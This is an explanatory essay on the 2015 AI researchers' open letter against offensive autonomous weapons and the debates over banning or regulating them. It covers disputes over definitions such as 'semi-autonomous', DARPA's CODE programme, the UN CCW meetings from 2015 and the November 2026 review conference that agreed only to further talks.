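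Tom Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marines commando, used the letter's own comparison to argue against a ban in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* He asked whether the United States should have declined to develop the M16 if it had known in the late 1940s that simple, effective rifles were coming. Simpson argued that a ban makes sense only if rivals also keep to it, and that they won't when people can build the weapon in a basement. He treated the proposal as a ban that the West would impose on itself. That is not quite fair, since the letter's precedents are international agreements.

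His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that defending against a swarm of armed drones will take another swarm, so the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons no longer holds. Walsh had relied on that distinction in answering the robotics researcher Jai Galliott, who called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015). Galliott had pointed out that navies already used the Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Walsh replied that the Phalanx was defensive and that the signatories had "nothing against defensive weapons". Walsh's reply works less well for a swarm, which could be used to defend a city or attack one, than for a gun fixed to a ship.

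Paulo Santos, an AI researcher from Brazil, had signed the letter "as a pacifist" but still thought a ban would fail. In *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, a written debate among three authors in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he estimated that any robotics laboratory could, within weeks, build a machine that tracked and shot at anything moving, though it would get stuck at the first staircase. He argued that a ban would drive this work underground, and that inspectors would struggle to tell whether a human or a program was controlling a supposedly remote-controlled weapon, because the two could look identical. Santos preferred that regulators examine each weapon case by case and hold whoever ordered its use responsible for what it did.

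Monika Chansoria, writing from India, also preferred regulation, but mainly because autonomous weapons might one day protect civilians from terrorists. Roff wanted both a ban and regulation. Roff answered the claim that a ban was unrealistic by saying that states had banned blinding lasers before anyone used them in war, and that some militaries could already have put limited learning software into weapons but had held back because of the risk.

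Wendell Wallach supported a ban but thought the comparison with lasers had limits. A blinding laser is easy to define, and its use is easy to prove afterwards. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and his *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* says the difference between an autonomous weapon and a non-autonomous one may be "a few lines of code or a switch". CODE is a good example, because an inspector looking at a drone from outside might not notice that it was running new software.

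Russell had a partial answer by 2023. He accepted that nobody could stop the software from spreading and proposed that a treaty control the physical weapons instead. Terrorists could convert a few hobby drones, but at that scale human pilots would do the job better. Making millions of weapons takes a factory, which inspectors can find. Russell also suggested that human-piloted weapons should have a physical gap between the onboard computer and the circuits that fire, so that changing the software could not make them autonomous. An aircraft built this way could still run CODE to search for targets and recommend attacks, but it could not fire when the radio link was down.

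### Banning something without a definition

Walsh told Communications of the ACM that the letter was deliberately imprecise about what "autonomous" meant. He said diplomats would need room to bargain at the last minute and would "take a very pragmatic view". The letter's one-sentence definition doesn't explain what counts as selecting a target or as human intervention. The Cipher Brief's *Killer robots drive concern* pointed out in 2017 that the words "offensive" and "meaningful human control" made the letter more flexible than the Campaign's call for a "comprehensive, pre-emptive prohibition" on fully autonomous weapons, but left more terms to define.

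The Future of Life Institute was already funding work on one of these terms, "meaningful human control". In July 2015 it awarded $104,000 to Roff and Article 36, the British group that had coined the phrase, to study what it should require. Roff told Popular Science that everyone liked the way the phrase sounded, "but what does it mean?"

Roff then complained that supporters of regulation had the same problem, since they never specified what they would regulate. Roff (2016) proposed a dividing line in *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*. A weapon that searches for a target matching a programmed description is merely automatic, however sophisticated, and states should regulate its use. A weapon that can learn and change its intermediate goals during a mission is autonomous, and states should ban it. CODE fits neither category neatly. Its aircraft could switch tasks when something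 unexpected appeared, but DARPA did not publicly describe them as learning in flight.

The British government cited the lack of a definition as a reason to refuse a ban. In 2016 Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, answered a letter from AI researchers asking Britain to consider a ban. He wrote that fully autonomous systems did not exist and might never exist, and that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define". Russell did not say whether the researchers' letter was the July 2015 one, which addresses no particular government.

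Russell objected that Britain did have a definition, and an unusually demanding one. It required a machine capable of accepting "higher-level intent", and classed weapons that followed identifiable rules as merely "automated". On that definition Britain could promise never to build autonomous weapons without giving up anything it might want, and a treaty banning them would ban nothing. A 2017 British reply in Article 36's *UK government* supports this criticism. The government first used its definition to conclude that fully autonomous weapons did not exist, then wrote that it was hard to prohibit "something we are unable to define". It may have meant that *states* had not agreed on a definition, which was true, and it wanted the next round of UN talks to produce one.

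## What examples did campaigners and diplomats use at the United Nations?

Campaigners and diplomats at the UN mostly argued about autonomous weapons in general terms, and the Campaign's account of the April 2015 debates does not record anyone mentioning CODE. That year, two prominent supporters of a ban both used the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile as their example of a current weapon.

### A week without power to negotiate

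The second CCW meeting on autonomous weapons ran from 13 to 17 April 2015, about six weeks before Russell's *Nature* comment. The meeting had no power to negotiate a treaty. States had agreed only to "discuss the questions", according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The German chair, Michael Biontino, would then write a report on his own responsibility.

Delegates from 90 countries attended, 76 of them parties to the convention. The fullest account of the week is *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015). Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign, so the report is one side's summary, though it quotes the other side at length.

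Delegates spent much of the week trying to work out what they were discussing. In the opening debate, 18 countries expressed interest in "meaningful human control", the phrase the Campaign wanted at the centre of a treaty. France called the phrase too vague, and India said its doubts had deepened since the previous year. Even Pakistan, which wanted a ban, said it was "equally confused".

The United States preferred to speak of human judgment, which it said people should exercise when developing and buying a weapon as well as when using it. Israel similarly argued that an autonomous weapon would not really make decisions, because it would operate as people had designed and programmed it. If a drone found a missile launcher while out of contact, the American and Israeli approach might treat the engineers who taught it to recognise launchers and the commander who sent it out as having together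 supplied enough judgment. Most campaigners would have wanted a person to decide whether to attack that particular launcher.

### Russell and Scharre on the first day

Russell spoke in the first technical session. Gubrud, who was in the room, described the talk on a New Atlantis blog (2015). Russell told the diplomats that computers could already recognise faces and a thousand categories of object as well as people could, and in milliseconds. He showed a clip of small, algorithm-controlled quadcopters from Vijay Kumar's laboratory building something together. Kumar also worked on DARPA's FLA programme. Russell said a Terminator would be "embarrassingly slow, inaccurate, and ineffective" compared with tiny armed drones. He wanted delegates to ask where an arms race would end, not just whether the next weapon was acceptable.

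Neither Gubrud nor Wareham mentions CODE in describing the talk. Russell's example of cooperating aircraft, as Gubrud reported it, was university research, although DARPA had announced a military programme for such aircraft three months earlier.

According to Wareham, Russell also told the meeting that defining autonomy was "straight-forward" and that inspectors should be able to examine a weapon's software or hardware and judge whether it allowed meaningful human control. He was less optimistic in 2023, when he wanted a treaty to control the physical weapons instead. Asked where AI researchers stood, he said they were in the process of taking a position, since silence would risk their reputation. The open letter followed in July.

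Scharre spoke in the same session. In the text that CNAS published, he gave three reasons why a military might want autonomous weapons:

- **Speed.** At least 30 countries already had defensive systems that could shoot down incoming rockets and missiles faster than a person could authorise each shot.
- **Lost communications.** A military might want to keep hunting moving targets when it could not reach its drones.
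- **Fear of rivals.** A country might build them because it thought others would.

The second reason is the closest to CODE, but Scharre did not name a programme. He expected the first autonomous weapons to be loitering missiles, cyber weapons or undersea vehicles that hunt submarines, because few civilians would be nearby.

Scharre's main warning was that opposing weapons could react to each other and set off a "flash war", much as automated trading had knocked nearly 10 per cent off the US stock market within minutes in May 2010. Countries would keep their algorithms secret, so nobody could predict how the two sides' systems would interact. He proposed that states agree "rules of the road". Gubrud shared the fear but distrusted his proposal, and asked in the meeting whether talks on such rules would end up making killer robots legal.

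### Where governments stood

Several governments had changed or sharpened their positions since 2014. The main groups in April 2015, as Wareham recorded them, were:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Supported a ban in advance | Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador, Ghana, Holy See, Pakistan, Palestine |
| Wanted a ban kept under consideration | Croatia, Ireland, Sri Lanka and others |
| Had no plans to acquire such weapons, but did not back a ban | Britain, Canada, France, Japan |
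| Kept open the option of acquiring them | Israel, United States |

Egypt also supported a ban but did not attend, and Zimbabwe joined later in the year, bringing the total to nine. None of the nine was a leading developer of military robots. Gubrud understood Croatia to be calling "unequivocally" for a ban, but Wareham quotes it as saying, less strongly, that a prohibition "should not be something unthinkable".

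Britain said that autonomous weapons "do not exist and may never exist", which its defence secretary repeated to AI researchers in 2016. It also considered existing law sufficient. Its delegation listed ten questions that British targeting staff ask before an attack, and argued that a machine would need programming beyond anything then foreseen to answer them. Germany ruled out acquiring weapons that made life-and-death decisions alone, and it too thought that no state seemed to be developing them.

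In the U.S. Delegation's *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015), Michael Meier narrowed the discussion further, saying the meeting was about future weapons and therefore not about remotely piloted aircraft or other existing systems. Russia likewise reminded delegates that they had agreed not to discuss drones. Meier also said that Directive 3000.09 "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

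CODE would have been hard to classify under that rule because the software was new, but DARPA meant it for aircraft the military already owned. A campaigner who raised it could have expected the objection that the aircraft were existing drones and the software was unfinished.

Iraq said that Islamic State forces had obtained armed drones on the black market, and asked how anyone would keep autonomous weapons from terrorists. China asked an invited speaker about swarms, which its delegate pictured as masses of weapons attacking a city like insects. Human Rights Watch cited earlier treaties on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, all of which military lawyers had called unnecessary. Belarus illustrated the problem of accountability with the example of a pensioner who put a cat in a microwave.

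Reporters gave more specific examples. Wareham's list of press coverage includes stories about South Korea's sentry robot and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. Another, published by Vocativ on the third day of the meeting, was about LOCUST, a US Navy project for launching swarms of cheap drones that work together.

### The missile that supporters of a ban did name

Gubrud read the opening statement of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), one of the Campaign's founding groups. ICRAC (2015) called for a ban and warned of arms races, but did not name any weapons. Gubrud had been more concrete in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the day before.

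Gubrud wrote there that it had long been possible to build weapons that "hunt and kill on their own". He gave the example of the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small American cruise missile meant to circle over a battlefield searching for anything that resembled a tank, a missile launcher or a person. The military cancelled it in 2005 amid doubts about whether it was reliable, controllable and legal. The case helps both sides a little, because it shows that the idea was old and engineers took it seriously, but also that the Pentagon could reject such a weapon without a treaty.

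His current example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which was entering production and due for deployment in 2018. In Lockheed Martin's video, the missile could pick one ship out of an enemy fleet, steer around unexpected threats and plan its final approach to get past the ship's defences. Gubrud added that several of the missiles might communicate and work as a team, as in CODE, except that CODE had a human supervisor.

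At a DARPA robotics contest in December 2013, Gubrud had asked officials whether the missile was an autonomous weapon and so needed senior review, but they didn't answer. John Markoff of the *New York Times* later got confirmation that it was classified as semi-autonomous, which exempted it from that review.

Because of its label, the missile was a better example for the Campaign's side than a weapon everyone agreed was autonomous. Governments that said autonomous weapons did not exist had to class missiles like this one as something else. A treaty that used the Pentagon's definitions might ban weapons that nobody admitted to building but still allow this one.

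Heather Roff had used the same missile as an example in *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva on 12 January 2015, nine days before DARPA announced CODE. Roff divided a weapon's work into moving, navigating, targeting and triggering. Israel's Harpy, which attacks radar transmitters, could do most of this alone, but militaries called it semi-autonomous because a person had chosen the kind of target beforehand. To Roff, the anti-ship missile seemed to belong roughly in the same group, though it was more sophisticated. It could choose among several ships that were valid targets, and it was unclear how that choice was made or by whom.

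Roff was more cautious than Gubrud, and wrote that no military had yet fielded an autonomous weapon. The post was mainly about the next generation of weapons. Roff asked whether weapons that could not "check in" with a person, because there were too many of them or too little bandwidth, would have to be 50, 80 or 99 per cent accurate before anyone let them fire. Roff also complained that the directive did not define "operator", so a programmer who picked the images a weapon learned from might count as the human who had selected its targets. CODE would have suited the argument well had Roff written a little later, because DARPA's announcement the following week was about the same shortage of bandwidth and operators.

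### Was "semi-autonomous" a real distinction?

Roff called it a distinction without a difference, and Gubrud agreed. Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz defended it. In exchanges with Gubrud, they proposed a slightly different wording, under which a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that "a human has decided are to be engaged". Gubrud thought this clarified very little, and wrote that the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous if a person only had to name the target.

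Scharre's stronger argument to the diplomats was that most homing missiles can detect targets only in a narrow area and can't linger to search it, so the person who launches one at a ship has in practice chosen what it will hit. He and Horowitz also pointed to a German torpedo of the Second World War that steered towards propeller noise. They argued that if it was an autonomous weapon, militaries had been using such weapons for 70 years and the whole debate was "a lot of fuss for nothing".

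A commander might order a missile attack on a cruiser sailing with four other ships. If the missile locks on to the cruiser before launch and flies straight at it, Scharre's description fits. The missile might instead fly for half an hour, find that the ships have moved, and compare each of them with a stored description. The commander has still chosen the cruiser as the target, but the software determines which ship is the cruiser. Gubrud pointed out that the software can only calculate how well a ship matches. If it had to be certain of a match, it would never attack anything, so someone has to accept a chance of hitting the wrong ship, possibly a cruise liner.

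That seems to describe accurately what the missile does, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon mislabelled it, because the official definition depends on what the weapon is *intended* to attack, and human crews misidentify ships too. Gubrud proposed changing the definition so that any weapon that completes an attack without further human intervention would count as autonomous, however well it carries out somebody's wishes.

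He accepted that this would make many existing missiles autonomous. He suggested that a treaty list the older kinds of weapon it would allow, permit automatic defences within limits, and ban hunting weapons such as the anti-ship missile. The treaty would also forbid autonomous weapons to search for a general class of target or to rank targets as the situation changed. CODE aircraft that attacked a newly found launcher without human approval would have broken the rule against searching, and probably the rule against ranking.

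### Did the Campaign use CODE later?

The Campaign's response welcoming the open letter, its November 2015 statement to the CCW and its review of the year do not mention CODE. These texts are short and were mostly written to win votes for further talks, so they had little room for technical examples. The omission is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in a long report on weapons programmes.

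Noel Sharkey, speaking for ICRAC (2016), came closest to making an argument about CODE at the third CCW meeting, in April 2016. He warned of swarms controlled by one person, who could watch the group but could not examine each attack, and argued that nobody could call that meaningful control. He also said that several states were openly rushing to develop autonomous tanks, aircraft, ships and submarines, but added, "We will not name names here". He told the delegates that a quick internet search would reveal a great deal.

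Sharkey did not explain his reticence. A plausible reason is that the CCW decides by consensus, so campaigners needed the agreement of the governments they would have been accusing. His objection also fits some versions of CODE better than others. A supervisor who must click "Yes" before every strike can examine each attack if the link is good enough to carry a photograph, but no supervisor can examine attacks by six aircraft that are out of contact.

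The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also weakened its own case about American policy. The US directive allowed senior officials to approve fully autonomous lethal systems, as Gubrud had explained in April 2015, but the Campaign's review of the year, *2015* (2015), described it as permitting full autonomy only for non-lethal force.

### From the open letter to a formal expert group

The open letter was more useful to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots than the example of any single weapon. The Campaign's *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) noted that Russell and Roff had both addressed the April meeting and signed the letter, and identified the CCW's decision on 13 November as the next milestone. Toby Walsh joined the Campaign's lobbying at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York that October.

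At the November meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked for a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which could meet for longer than one week a year and prepare the way for negotiations. States agreed only to a third week of informal talks, in April 2016, but they asked that meeting to agree by consensus on recommendations for further work. The Campaign considered this a real improvement on a mandate just to talk.

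According to the United Nations (2025), the CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up the formal group a year later, in December 2016, and from 2023 the group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", again by consensus. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly urged the CCW's members to finish those elements "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the Campaign now calls itself, counted more than 70 states that had said by August 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW.

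The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The chair's colleagues praised the consensus as an important basis for the coming review conference (United Nations, 2026). Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks for Lex International, thought the report was heavily watered down.

### The review conference of November 2026

States then had to decide at the Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva that November, whether to start negotiating. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text.

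The majority kept making concessions. It accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts instead of a "protocol". At about two on Saturday morning, 21 November, the draft still committed states to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions", "restrictions" and "negotiate". An hour and a half later, the prohibitions had been removed and states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

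Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blamed Russia for blocking formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to both American and Russian opposition. The two accounts are compatible, since Løvold also said that both countries cut down the text but only Russia held out against the word "negotiate" on the last night.

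The talks will continue for two more years, until 2028, and states have not settled whether the instrument will be legally binding. Max Tegmark, whose institute had hosted the 2015 letter, called the result "an empty agreement". Løvold concluded that governments serious about legal rules would now have to pursue them outside the CCW, in a forum where no single state can veto them.
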